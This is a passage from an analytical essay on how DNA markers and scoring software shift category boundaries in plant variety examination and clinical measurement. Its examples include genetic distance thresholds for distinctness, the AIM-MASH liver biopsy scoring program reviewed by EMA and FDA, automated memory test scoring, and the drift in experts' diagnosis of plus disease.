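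The Dutch design partly answers the first objection, because it limits the office to 14 fixed markers. But the one-in-a-trillion figure covers only accidents. A breeder who knew the 14 markers could cross a protected rose with another variety and look for offspring that kept the protected rose's appearance but differed at three of the markers. UPOV raised a similar worry that, under a related proposal, breeders might start selecting "new" varieties from within protected ones. They have no incentive to do this while examiners would reject the results. The second objection applies however few markers the office uses.

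Easier distinctness helps breeders protect their own varieties but also helps competitors protect near-copies. Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, opposed relying on markers alone. Its *Use of DNA-based markers in testing for Distinctness, Uniformity and Stability (DUS)* (2011, updated 2019) warned that accepting a single difference in a DNA pattern could shrink the minimum distance between varieties, though it described such decisions as "not yet" acceptable.

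The standard for uniformity would change too. In preliminary results for the 40 wheat varieties, only 15 had no deviating plant among the 48 tested. Janis and Smith (2007) point out in *Technological Change and the Design of Plant Variety Protection Regimes* that molecular data might lower the threshold for distinctness while raising the one for uniformity.

### Using a marker to detect a listed trait

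UPOV's *Guidance on the Use of Biochemical and Molecular Markers* (2020) accepts markers for two purposes. An office may use a marker to detect a characteristic it already examines, or use genetic distance to help choose which existing varieties to grow beside the candidate.

Herbicide tolerance is the simplest example of a listed trait that can be tested with a DNA marker. Examiners can spray the plants and see which survive, but spraying is hard to organise in an ordinary trial. If breeders inserted a known gene for tolerance, a laboratory can look for a marker linked to that gene instead. The office must check that the link is reliable and test as many plants as it would have sprayed. Two varieties that tolerate the herbicide because of different genes still have the same state of the characteristic, so the genetic difference does not make them distinct.

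DNA markers are harder to use for tomato mosaic virus, because either of two genes can make a tomato resistant to one strain of the virus and a reliable marker exists for only one of them. If the laboratory finds the resistant version of that gene, the office can skip the usual test of infecting plants without changing what "resistant" means. If it does not, the tomato may still be resistant because of the other gene, so the office must run the infection test. It must also run the test whenever the breeder claims that the variety is susceptible.

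This approach suits traits that depend on one or a few genes. Yang, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming barriers to the registration of new plant varieties*, searched for such genes in British barley. They found locations in the genome with a large effect on 14 of the 28 characteristics that examiners use, and doubted that anyone could make markers for the other 14.

### Using genetic distance to decide what to grow

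Offices already use written descriptions to leave obviously different varieties out of the growing trial. UPOV calls these varieties "distinct plus", meaning the recorded difference is large enough, with a safety margin, for the office to decide without a side-by-side comparison.

France's GEVES added DNA to this process for the parent lines of hybrid maize, where about 350 new lines had to be compared with a collection of about 3,000. The method combines two numbers for each pair:

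- The visible distance, calculated by software called GAIA, adds up the differences between the two descriptions. Larger differences count for more, as do characteristics that vary little with the weather.
- The genetic distance, called Rogers' distance, runs from 0 to 1. For pure lines it equals the share of markers at which the two lines differ.

GEVES tested whether genetic distance matched what examiners notice. It grew 504 pairs of maize lines side by side, read 60 markers in each line, and asked maize experts to rate how similar the plants looked. The experts rated no pair with a genetic distance above 0.15 as similar or very close. GEVES then proposed calling a pair "distinct plus" if its visible distance is at least 6, or if its visible distance is between 2 and 6 and its genetic distance is at least 0.2. Examiners grow the remaining pairs.

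Finding no exceptions among 504 pairs is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out rare ones. Even if all 504 had been above 0.15, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Comparing 350 new lines with 3,000 old ones involves more than a million pairs, so even a low rate could produce many exceptions. The higher cut-off of 0.2 and the requirement of some visible difference both reduce this risk.

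A hypothetical case illustrates the effect of the genetic threshold. The collection contains four varieties that might resemble a candidate, and the office follows the French rule with a threshold of either 0.20 or 0.25.

| Existing variety | Visible distance | Genetic distance | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.25 | Result if grown side by side |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.10 | Not grown | Not grown | Distinct |
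| B | 4 | 0.12 | Grown | Grown | Distinct |
| C | 3 | 0.22 | Not grown | Grown | Not distinct |
| D | 1 | 0.40 | Grown | Grown | Distinct |

The visible distance of 3 between the candidate and variety C comes from descriptions that examiners wrote in different years, and most of it is due to the weather. If the two grew in the same field, nobody could tell them apart. With a threshold of 0.25, the office grows C for comparison and refuses the application. With a threshold of 0.20, it never compares the two, and the candidate gets protection. The office applies the same definition of distinctness in both cases, and its examiners would make the same judgement if they saw the plants.

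Raising the threshold catches more pairs like this one, but each extra comparison takes up land and an examiner's time. A Dutch procedure for French beans adds a second check instead. The office uses DNA to choose the varieties for the first season's trial, leaving out any that clearly differ from the breeder's description of the candidate. After that season, it compares a full description of the candidate's visible traits with the descriptions of every variety in the collection. If the DNA search missed a similar variety, examiners can still find it and grow it in the second season.

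How much this matters depends on how closely genetic and visible distance agree. French experts found a weak relationship between the two among 28 varieties of oilseed rape, so any genetic threshold would lead to different decisions from visible distance for some pairs. UPOV considers it harmless if DNA leads an office to grow a pair unnecessarily, since the trial will show the difference. The dangerous error is to skip a pair that examiners would have found indistinguishable. The known disagreements in oilseed rape all involved pairs that had passed a growing trial, so they could not show how often this error occurs. To find out, UPOV advised analysing varieties that offices had rejected, or running both systems in parallel on new candidates.

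### Soybean, wheat and barley

Offices still rarely use genetic distance to choose which varieties to compare. Macdonald found that European offices did so for only a small number of species. Argentina has used UPOV's combined model for soybean since 2019. It considered more than 800 varieties when selecting its markers, including most of the known varieties suited to the country. This coverage does not show how often the method leaves out a variety that should have been grown. In June 2026 UPOV reported that a commercial supplier had stopped selling the set of markers Argentina relied on, so the country had to find other ways to keep the model running.

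France wants to extend the method to bread wheat because its trials have grown from 50,592 possible pairs to compare in 2013 to 180,815 in 2024. In a study published by UPOV (2026), GEVES genotyped 739 wheat varieties and selected 4,403 markers. Experts scored pairs growing side by side, and pairs with a low genetic distance generally looked similar.

The team then applied a provisional rule to the 1,028 pairs in its 2025 trial. The rule would keep the 338 pairs with a visible distance of up to 7.5. It would drop 634 pairs with a visible distance between 7.5 and 15 and a genetic distance above 0.25, saving 62% of the comparisons. GEVES called these thresholds "a good first hypothesis". The method's accuracy depends on how many of the 634 dropped pairs the experts would have found hard to tell apart.

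Britain is trying to predict the visible characteristics themselves. In genomic prediction, a program learns from varieties whose DNA and notes are both on record, then estimates a new variety's notes from its DNA alone. The British project uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Examiners would compare the predicted notes with the collection before the first growing trial. According to *Molecular markers to machine learning* (Ramans-Harborough, 2025), this could shorten the testing of spring barley from two or three years to two. The government has paid to genotype the remaining 30% or so of the barley collection and to check the program's selections in live trials. In September 2025, the researchers were still preparing their results for publication.

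Prediction will work much better for some characteristics than for others. Yang and colleagues estimated the heritability of each barley trait, meaning the share of the variation in recorded notes that comes from genetic differences. Heritability was 1.00 for the number of rows in the ear and 0.10 for the ear's shape. If the effects of genes add together, the correlation between predicted and recorded notes cannot exceed the square root of heritability, which is about 0.32 for ear shape. Ramans-Harborough likewise reports that the program is best at finding relevant markers for highly heritable traits controlled by one or a few genes.

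Roberts, Neugebauer and colleagues, in *Integrating genomic prediction into crop DUS testing*, propose also using prediction after the trial, by combining the predicted difference between two varieties with the measured one. They found that this could significantly improve decisions in perennial ryegrass, a cross-pollinated crop in which distinctness is hard to establish. They describe the approach as respecting the primacy of the visible plant, and it does estimate a visible characteristic. But two pairs of varieties with identical trial results could then get different decisions because their DNA differs, which the existing selection methods do not allow.

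UPOV surveyed its members' use of markers in 2026. Its working party on testing methods thought the results useful for setting priorities, such as developing common marker sets, and proposed repeating the survey periodically.

### Must the difference be visible?

Yang and colleagues want to replace visible traits entirely with genomic distance. They studied 805 barley varieties that Britain had accepted since testing began. NIAB and Scotland's SASA had both described 395 of them, and on average only about two-thirds of their notes matched exactly. The varieties had also become more alike over time, especially in spring barley. Breeders selecting for yield tend to end up with short plants and upright ears, so improved varieties look increasingly like earlier ones. To make a new variety distinct, breeders must spend effort producing an unusual combination of traits that farmers haven't asked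 for.

The mismatched notes are weaker evidence against growing trials than they first appear. NIAB and SASA scored the plants in different environments, while examiners judge distinctness by growing two varieties together. The average discrepancy was also only 0.55 of a note, and distinctness normally requires a difference of two notes. The mismatches are stronger evidence against the stored descriptions that offices use to decide which varieties to grow.

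The study also cannot show how many useful varieties the present system excludes, because its panel contained only varieties that had passed. But Wallace confirms a growing problem in spring barley, where genetic gains do not show clearly in the plants' appearance.

To illustrate the proposed replacement, Yang and colleagues required a minimum genetic distance of 0.05, a figure they called arbitrary. Only four of 326,836 pairs fell below it. They also simulated the offspring of two closely related parents, and the threshold rejected 13% of them, or 59.6% when the first generation was crossed back to a parent. The rule would therefore stop some near-copies. But this test also lacked varieties that examiners had refused, so nobody can tell how many of those the rule would let through. The correlation between genetic and visible distance levelled off at about 0.60, which means that they share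 only about 36% of their variation. Switching from one to the other would probably change many decisions.

DNA testing is faster than the present examination and looks much cheaper, at about £40 for more than 40,000 markers against £1,040 per candidate. The difference shrinks if the test must also check uniformity, because reading 20 seeds separately would cost £800, although a laboratory could save money by pooling seeds.

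The best argument for the visible standard is that an exclusive right rewards progress, and a change in DNA is not progress until it appears in the plant. Würtenberger (2023) makes this argument in *Role and Importance of Phenotype/Genotype for the Granting of PVP and EDV-Status*, with examples that include better disease resistance and cut flowers that last longer. He also relies on the UPOV Convention, which defines a variety partly by the "expression" of characteristics that result from its genes. On this view, even a reliable genetic test would not establish distinctness, because it would measure the genes rather than their expression.

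But the present test does not require progress either. Early laws required a difference in "important" characteristics, but Janis and Smith explain that offices soon stopped reading this as requiring agronomic merit, and the word later disappeared from the standard. A barley variety can be distinct because of the type of hair on a small stalk inside the ear. In June 2026 China told UPOV's working party that it receives large numbers of applications for some crops, including some based on small differences of no commercial relevance. These varieties have the required expressed difference but do not deserve a reward in Würtenberger's sense.

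His principle and Yang's complaint are also closer than they seem. Higher yield and longer shelf life are both expressed advantages, even if nobody can see them by looking at a plant. A high-yielding barley is kept out because yield is not on the list of characteristics that examiners compare. An office can extend that list without accepting unexpressed DNA differences, and British committees recently did so by approving a special test for pro-anthocyanidin, a chemical compound, in barley. Adding yield would be much harder because it depends heavily on soil and weather.

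For China's problem, DNA may be more useful as a warning. A candidate that differs from a protected variety in one trivial trait and hardly at all in its DNA may be an "essentially derived" variety, which its breeder cannot sell without permission from the protected variety's owner. Yang and colleagues suggest treating candidates below the genetic threshold as essentially derived. Würtenberger objects that even here only the visible plant can show whether the new variety deserves independence, but an office could at least use a low genetic distance to choose which cases to examine.

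Macdonald doubts that genetics can make these decisions objective. Someone still has to choose the threshold, so genetics only moves the arbitrary choice to a different step. The evidence supports him. The barley threshold was an arbitrary illustration, and the wheat threshold was a first hypothesis. The scale also depends on the markers. In the new French wheat study, genetic distances clustered around 0.4, while in earlier work with another type of marker they clustered around 0.7. A threshold of 0.25 therefore means something different with each set, and an office that has to change its markers, as Argentina might have had to, would need to recalibrate the threshold.

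Setting a published threshold can still be worthwhile. It applies to every applicant, and breeders can challenge it before anyone's application depends on it. An examiner's private sense of what is clear is hard to challenge in this way. But a badly chosen threshold leads to the same mistake in every case, whereas examiners who disagree make different mistakes.

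## What happens to clinical categories when software assigns the score?

Doctors often divide a continuous range into numbered classes, much as plant examiners do with notes. Liver scarring builds up gradually, but a pathologist records it as one of five stages, and a drug trial may admit patients at stage 2 but not those at stage 1. Software that assigns the stage may apply the old boundary more consistently or move it. It may also measure scarring so finely that the stages become unnecessary.

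Liver biopsies provide the most detailed evidence because regulators in Europe and the United States have both examined a program that scores them. The program, AIM-MASH, is for trials of drugs against metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Doctors used to call the disease NASH, so older documents call the program AIM-NASH.

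### The grades and what depends on them

A pathologist examines thin slices of the biopsy under a microscope and scores four features. One slice has a general stain that shows the cells, and another has a stain that colours scar tissue.

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat (steatosis), share of liver cells | Under 5% | 5–33% | 34–66% | Over 66% | – |
| Inflammation, clusters of immune cells per field of view | None | Under 2 | 2–4 | Over 4 | – |
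| Ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) | None | Few | Many | – | – |
| Scarring (fibrosis) | None | Slight, in one type of location | In two types of location | Bridges between regions | Cirrhosis |

The grades for fat, inflammation and ballooning add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. According to *A data-driven approach to decode metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, the score's designers explicitly said it should not define a diagnosis of steatohepatitis, but people often wrongly use a score of 4 or more for that purpose.

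Trials commonly require a score of at least 4, with at least 1 point for each feature, and fibrosis at stage 2 or 3. A patient with grade 2 inflammation, grade 1 fat and grade 1 ballooning just meets the score requirement. If another pathologist decides that the few swollen cells are not really ballooned, the score falls to 3 and the patient is turned away.

The same judgement can decide whether the drug worked. Trials usually count MASH as resolved when ballooning is 0 and inflammation is 0 or 1, so scoring ballooning one grade lower can change a patient's result from failure to success. The other common measure of success is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage.

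### From a slide to a grade

PathAI, a Boston company, built AIM-MASH in two steps, which the European Medicines Agency describes in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). The company first trained neural networks to label each pixel of a scanned slide as fat, inflammation, a ballooned cell, scar tissue or something else. The training material included 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. The networks also learned to recognise normal fibrous tissue, such as the tissue just under the liver's outer capsule, which the program excludes when it stages fibrosis.

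A second set of networks, called graph neural networks, converts the labelled image into grades. They represent the tissue as connected regions, so they can use the arrangement of features as well as their amount. Arrangement matters for fibrosis because the stage depends on where the scars are and whether they join up. The networks were trained on slides that ten pathologists had graded.

Those ten pathologists did not always agree, so the program also estimated each one's bias. If one of them tended to grade 0.3 points higher than the others, the program could learn to correct for that. When it scores a new slide, it leaves out these individual corrections and reports what EMA calls the "unbiased estimate". But the estimate is unbiased only relative to the group. If all ten pathologists were too quick to call a cell ballooned, the program would learn to do the same. In practice, the criterion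 is therefore roughly what these ten people would have decided together.

### What the pathologist can change

A pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other diseases and reviews the four scores. In the workflow that EMA examined, the pathologist accepts a score that differs from their own by no more than one point. If the difference is two points or more, a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

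In the main validation study, pathologists disagreed with the program by one step in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two steps in only 0.27% to 1.83%. The rule therefore leaves the program's grade in place in nearly all disagreements, although a single step can decide whether a patient enters a trial or counts as a success.

The rule exists because pathologists vary considerably, and letting each of them correct every one-step difference would bring back much of that variation. But the rule also makes the pathologist more of a check on gross errors than an independent judge of where the boundary lies. The validation results support this. For fibrosis, agreement with an expert panel was 0.636 when the program worked alone and 0.653 with a pathologist's review, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the other three features, review changed agreement by no more than 0.003.

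The few rejected slides cause a different problem, because people score them while the program effectively scores the rest. The EMA advised drug developers to check whether the drug's apparent effect depends on how they score those slides.

### Agreement with a panel

The main validation tested whether a pathologist using AIM-MASH agreed with an expert panel about as well as a pathologist working alone. It used 1,501 biopsy cases from three drug trials. For each case, two expert pathologists set the reference score, and a third settled disagreements. Eight other pathologists scored cases by hand, with at least three scoring each case, and six scored them with the program's help.

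The study used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. On the five-stage fibrosis scale, an error of one stage gets 75% credit and an error of two stages gets 50%. PathAI had to show that the program's kappa was no more than 0.1 below that of the individual pathologists.

| Feature | Pathologist with AIM-MASH | Pathologist alone | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
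| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The program passed on all four features and was clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, which pathologists find hardest to grade consistently. It also improved agreement on whether MASH had resolved, from 0.370 to 0.532. This result matters more for trials than the averages because weighted kappa penalizes only lightly the one-step errors that change a patient's classification.

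Outperforming one pathologist may still be too easy a test, because AIM-MASH is meant to let a single pathologist do the work of a panel. EMA therefore considered agreement with the panel more relevant than the comparison with individuals. In an additional analysis, PathAI combined the individual readings into a second panel. The program agreed with the original panel slightly less than the second panel did, but the difference was within the 0.1 margin.

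The reference standard also came from PathAI's network of pathologists, and all the validation data were from the United States. EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation. If European pathologists tend to place a boundary elsewhere, this validation would not have detected it.

This seems most likely for ballooning. In a separate test, three pathologists checked whether the program had highlighted the right areas in small sections of tissue. Where at least one of them saw a ballooned cell, all three did only 55% of the time. One pathologist consistently counted a group of cells that neither the other two nor the program counted. That pathologist may have been making mistakes, or may have had a broader idea of what a ballooned cell is. The program's agreement with the other two does not by itself settle which idea is right.

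### The same slide twice

AIM-MASH is more consistent than pathologists. Its grades matched in 93% to 96% of comparisons when technicians scanned the same slides on three separate days, and in 85% to 91% when three sites scanned them. Pairs of pathologists reading the same cases agreed 45% to 70% of the time.

PathAI (2025), announcing approval for use in American trials, described the algorithm as "100% repeatable". This is true if the program receives exactly the same image, since five runs gave identical results. In practice, the instrument also includes the stain and the scanner. Across the three sites, the fibrosis stage differed in about 13% of comparisons. Some of the older slides were faded, which may explain some of the differences.

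The program also increased agreement between pathologists. On a set of 79 slides, the weighted kappa between pathologists using AIM-MASH was at least 0.906 for every feature. Without it, kappa for fibrosis ranged from 0.091 to 0.735. But much of the improvement comes from the workflow. Pathologists who accept the same suggested grade will agree even if it is wrong, so the evidence for accuracy has to come from the comparison with the panel.

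### More patients at stages 2 and 3

For inflammation and ballooning, AIM-MASH seems to reproduce the panel's boundary more consistently than individual readers do. For fibrosis, overall agreement barely changed, but the program put more patients in stages 2 and 3, the group that many trials are designed to enrol.

EMA had asked PathAI for the rate of each kind of error, which kappa does not show. Compared with individual readers, AIM-MASH correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel had placed in stages 2 and 3, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the other patients.

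Suppose the panel would put 500 of 1,000 screened patients in those stages. If AIM-MASH replaced individual readers, about 46 more of these 500 would meet the fibrosis requirement, but so would about 43 more of the other 500. The panel would have excluded almost half of these roughly 90 additional patients. Kappa for this division would not show the change, since it rose slightly, from 0.523 to 0.565.

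The program was worse than individual readers at recognising stage 1 and at ruling out stage 3. EMA considered it debatable whether this was due to chance or was systematic. The training data may be one cause, since only 13% of the slides used to train the fibrosis scoring were at stage 1 and 14% at stage 2, while 68% were at stage 3 or 4. PathAI gave the rare stages extra weight in training, but this does not add the variety that more slides would. The validation set was also uneven, with under 1% of cases at stage 0.

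If the shift is real, the boundary has in effect moved for patients at stage 1. That would not necessarily make the program worse than the readers it replaces, who miss more of the patients who should qualify. Trial designers could reasonably prefer either kind of error, depending on whether they worry more about slow recruitment or about treating people who have little scarring, but using AIM-MASH settles part of that choice even if nobody discusses it.

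### Drug trials scored again

PathAI also rescored five completed or ongoing trials using the algorithm without a pathologist's review. The statistical conclusion changed in one of them, FALCON 1, which tested the drug pegbelfermin in patients with stage 3 fibrosis. The trial's main measure was whether fibrosis or MASH improved after 24 weeks without the other getting worse. The pathologist's scores showed no statistically significant effect, but the algorithm's scores did.

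A more consistent instrument can produce this result even without moving the boundary. Suppose 30% of patients actually improve on a drug and 15% on a placebo. If random errors reverse the recorded outcome for one patient in five, the trial will show improvement in about 38% of patients on the drug and 29% on the placebo. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 9, and the trial needs about three and a half times as many patients to detect it.

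The new result doesn't prove that pegbelfermin works. The program might have found a real effect that noise had hidden, or the result might be due to chance, since PathAI ran the analysis after the trial ended and examined several trials. The pathologist's scores also favoured the drug, so the two methods differed less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, all the scorers found a significant benefit, but the response rate varied between them. The figures below show the share of patients whose activity score improved by at least two points.

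| Scorer | Resmetirom | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIM-MASH | 41% | 19% | 22 points |
| Central pathologist | 56% | 26% | 30 points |
| Second pathologist | 42% | 19% | 23 points |

AIM-MASH gave much lower rates than the central pathologist but almost the same rates as the second pathologist. Switching from the central pathologist to the second would therefore have changed the results about as much as switching to the software. This suggests that the human standard already varied between pathologists before automation, though the evidence comes from a single trial.

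The other trials showed similar changes. In one trial of semaglutide, the program's scores showed a clearer relation between dose and response, partly because the lower doses now appeared less effective. In another, which enrolled patients with cirrhosis, response rates for fat, inflammation and ballooning fell in both the drug and placebo groups. A phase 3 trial of resmetirom also had somewhat lower response rates in all groups, but the drug remained effective.

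EMA found these results reassuring because the changes went in both directions and gave no reason to suspect systematic bias. That seems right for comparisons within a trial, where the same instrument scores everyone, but the results are less reassuring for comparisons between trials. Comparing the central pathologist's 56% for resmetirom with the program's 19% for placebo would give a difference of 37 percentage points, while comparing the program's 41% for resmetirom with the pathologist's 26% for placebo would give only 15.

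### What the regulators accepted

EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion in February 2025. EMA said it was the agency's first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. A qualification opinion accepts a method for a stated purpose, so drug companies can rely on it without defending it from scratch each time.

EMA accepted AIM-MASH as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, for choosing patients and for judging results based on biopsies. The pathologist must review each score and accept or reject it. The acceptance covers one model of slide scanner and the locked version of the program that EMA examined. It does not cover using the program to judge progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome.

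The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified AIM-MASH on 8 December 2025, calling it the first AI drug development tool to be qualified by the agency. According to FDA (2025), pathologists remain "fully responsible for final interpretation" and must examine the whole slide as well as the program's output. The agency based its decision on evidence that pathologists using the program agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

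That is more modest than the claim in PathAI's announcement that the program is as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. EMA's conclusion lies between the two, since the agency found the program better than individual pathologists on two features and no worse on the others. Neither agency accepted AIM-MASH for diagnosing patients outside trials or replaced the old grades with new ones.

### Memory scores near a cut-off

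The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) is a short test of memory, attention, language and drawing, scored out of 30. In *Automated MoCA scoring for Arabic speakers using hybrid AI*, Rabaya, Qarariya and colleagues (2026) compared a psychologist's scores with a program's for 24 residents of a care home in Palestine. A score of 26 or more counted as normal, 18 to 25 as mild cognitive impairment, and 17 or less as dementia.

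Each person took the test once. The psychologist scored it during the session, and the program later scored the recordings and drawings from that session. This is a good design for studying reclassification because nobody took the test a second time, when practice or a bad day could have changed their performance, so any difference between the two scores had to come from the scoring or the recording.

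The two methods put 20 of the 24 people in the same category. All four disagreements were between neighbouring categories and involved scores near a cut-off. The program put two people whom the psychologist had classed as normal in a lower category, and both had poor audio recordings. It also moved one of the 11 people with dementia up to mild impairment and reclassified one of the six people with mild impairment.

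Leaving out the two poor recordings raises agreement from 83% to 91%, which helps locate the fault. But a clinic would need to detect bad recordings before it saw the psychologist's score, because otherwise a noisy room could make a healthy person look impaired.

The drawing tasks show how far an operational criterion can depart from the instruction it replaces. To give a point for the outline of a clock, the program calculates:

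circularity = 4π × area / perimeter²

A perfect circle scores 1, and the program accepts anything above 0.35. A square scores 0.79 and an equilateral triangle 0.60, so both would pass this part of the test. The low threshold makes sense for elderly people with unsteady hands. Rabaya and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 and found that 0.35 agreed best with the clinicians, but they tested it on the same 24 drawings they had used to choose it. Even then, the program's clock scores matched the clinicians' in only 71% of cases.

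With 24 people, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. No one moved between dementia and normal, but the sample is too small to rule out such errors. If the program misclassified one in five people with dementia as normal, there would still be a 9% chance of seeing no such error among 11 people. The researchers estimate that a proper comparison would need 150 to 200 participants. The study shows that a recording failure can move people across a cut-off, but not how often this would happen elsewhere. It also doesn't establish who actually had dementia, because it compared the program with the psychologist's MoCA scores rather than a specialist's diagnosis.

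### A boundary with a letter attached

Breast density is the proportion and arrangement of glandular and fibrous tissue in the breast. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram and also raises the risk of cancer. American radiologists sort density into four categories and count the upper two as dense. Since September 2024, a federal rule has required clinics to tell every woman whether her breasts are dense. If they are, the clinic explains in its letter that additional imaging may help find a cancer.

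The rule gives legal importance to the line between the second and third categories but sets no percentage. The American College of Radiology removed percentages from its definitions in 2013 so that a radiologist could class a breast as dense if tissue in one area might hide a tumour. Software that measures the total share of dense tissue would bring a percentage back. It could class such a breast as not dense even though a radiologist had correctly classed it as dense. A program trained on the categories radiologists assigned might avoid this error.

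Suppose radiologists at a clinic classify 450 of 1,000 women as having dense breasts. New software puts 400 in that group, including 30 whom the radiologists had put in the lower categories. The share falls by only five percentage points, but 110 women receive a different letter, because 80 lose the label and 30 gain it. Some of the 80 might have asked for an ultrasound scan if they had kept the label.

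A woman could also receive one letter before the clinic changes its software and the other a year later. She would conclude that her breasts had changed. The clinic could prevent this by scoring her earlier mammogram with the new software too, or by telling her that the method had changed.

### How every group can improve at once

Moving the boundary between clinical categories can make treatment look better even if nobody lives longer. Doctors call this stage migration or the Will Rogers effect. Alvan Feinstein and his colleagues coined the second name in 1985, after a joke credited to the American comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the one they moved to.

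Imagine seven patients with liver disease. The numbers are the years each one will live without a serious complication.

| | Mild group | Average | Severe group | Average |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Old boundary | 8, 14, 16, 18 | 14 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| New boundary | 14, 16, 18 | 16 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |

The new method moves the patient with eight years into the severe group. Both groups' averages rise, because eight years was the lowest figure in the mild group and is now the highest in the severe group. No patient's figure has changed, so the average for all seven remains 9.7 years.

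The effect occurs whenever the people who move from one group to the other have outcomes between the averages of the two groups. This can happen even when the new method is correct, for example when it finds scarring that the old one missed and the patient belongs in the severe group.

AIM-MASH could have this effect if it moves patients from fibrosis stage 1 to stage 2. Those patients would probably be sicker than most people at stage 1 and healthier than most at stage 2. A hospital that compared its stage 2 patients before and after adopting the program might then see an improvement that had nothing to do with their care. A randomised trial is much better protected, because the program scores the drug and placebo groups in the same way. But the risk returns when researchers compare a new trial with an old one that pathologists scored by hand.

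Looking at all the stages together removes the effect, as the constant average of 9.7 years shows. Researchers can also rescore the old biopsies with the new method if the slides have not faded too much.

### Measuring scarring without stages

If grades cause these problems, software could report the underlying quantity instead. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* describes AIM-MASH as producing quantitative measurements as well as the traditional grades, although the European and American decisions concern the grades.

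Other systems start with a measured quantity. *Artificial Intelligence in NAFLD* describes qFIBS, a method published in 2020 that treats fat, inflammation, ballooning and fibrosis as continuous. The method uses a microscope that detects tissue structures by their response to laser light. HistoIndex, the company behind the technology, proposed a fibrosis measure to the FDA in its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, which calls it "stain-free" and "fully quantitative". Working without a stain would remove one source of the variation that affected AIM-MASH.

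A continuous measure can detect changes that stages hide. Suppose a patient's scar tissue falls from 12% of the biopsy to 8%, but the remaining scars still form bridges. The patient stays at stage 3, and the trial records no improvement. Another patient might lose only a fraction of a percentage point of scar tissue, but count as a success because that loss breaks the last bridge. Comparing the average change in scar tissue would use information from both patients and would not require a boundary between stages.

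But the stage depends on where the scars are as well as how much scar tissue there is, so measuring the amount alone does not give a more exact stage. In the 2020 study, the correlation between the continuous measure and the pathologists' grades was 0.776 for fibrosis and 0.533 for ballooning, which means the two methods shared about 60% of their variation for fibrosis and only 28% for ballooning. Some of the difference must come from inconsistent grading, but some may come from measuring a different quality under the same name.

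Agreement with pathologists cannot show which explanation is right, and many specialists already doubt pathologists' scoring. *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey* questioned 23 liver doctors and 13 pathologists, and most of the liver doctors called conventional biopsy scoring an imperfect tool for evaluating the disease.

The more useful test is whether patients with less scar tissue, as measured by the software, later have fewer liver failures and deaths. If they do, researchers would have reason to prefer the new measurement even where it contradicts the pathologist's stage. Researchers would still need a cut-off to decide who may enter a trial, and doctors would need one to decide whom to treat. But they could choose it based on what happens to patients on either side, instead of trying to reproduce the cut-off pathologists used.

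## How stable was the expert standard before automation?

Software can have moved a cut-off only if the experts had one. Two pathologists often grade the same liver biopsy differently, and people who grade AI outputs revise their criteria as they work. Defenders of automation can therefore argue that the human standard was never fixed, so software cannot have departed from it.

This reply is stronger for some kinds of expert variation than for others. Experts may disagree with each other, one expert may be inconsistent from day to day, or a whole profession may slowly change its practice.

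If experts disagree with each other, a program that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily drifted, because a second expert might have disagreed too. To show drift, researchers have to compare the program with many experts and find that it differs from them as a group.

An expert's inconsistency limits how closely any program can match her. Suppose she makes random mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no cases. If she reads the cases twice, her answers will match on 82%, because she is right both times on 81% and wrong both times on 1%. A program that never made a mistake would match her on only 90%. Her mistakes on the other 10% would look like cases that the program had reclassified.

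If a profession's standard changes slowly, the result of comparing a program with experts depends on when the comparison is made. A program trained on old decisions will disagree more and more with current experts, even though only the experts have changed.

### The same eye photographs in 2007 and 2016

Babies born very early can develop retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the retina that can cause blindness. One important sign that an eye needs treatment is "plus disease", in which the vessels are unusually wide and twisted. Doctors call a milder form "pre-plus".

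*Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Moleta, Campbell and colleagues, 2017) compared how two groups of specialists, one recruited in 2007 and the other in 2016, classified the same 34 photographs. A normal eye scored 1, pre-plus 2 and plus 3. The average score was higher in 2016 for 30 of the 34 photographs. The later group classified fewer eyes as normal, more as plus, and about the same number as pre-plus. Yet the two groups ranked the photographs by severity in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.94.

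This looks like criterion drift that happened without any software. The photographs were the same, and no new edition of the international classification appeared between the two readings. The specialists still agreed about which eyes looked worse, but in 2016 they diagnosed plus disease at a milder stage.

Some of the shift might reflect who took part. Agreement within each group was poor, with an average weighted kappa of 0.36 in the first reading and 0.22 in the second. If individuals differ this much, one group could score nearly every photograph higher just because it included more specialists who diagnose plus disease readily.

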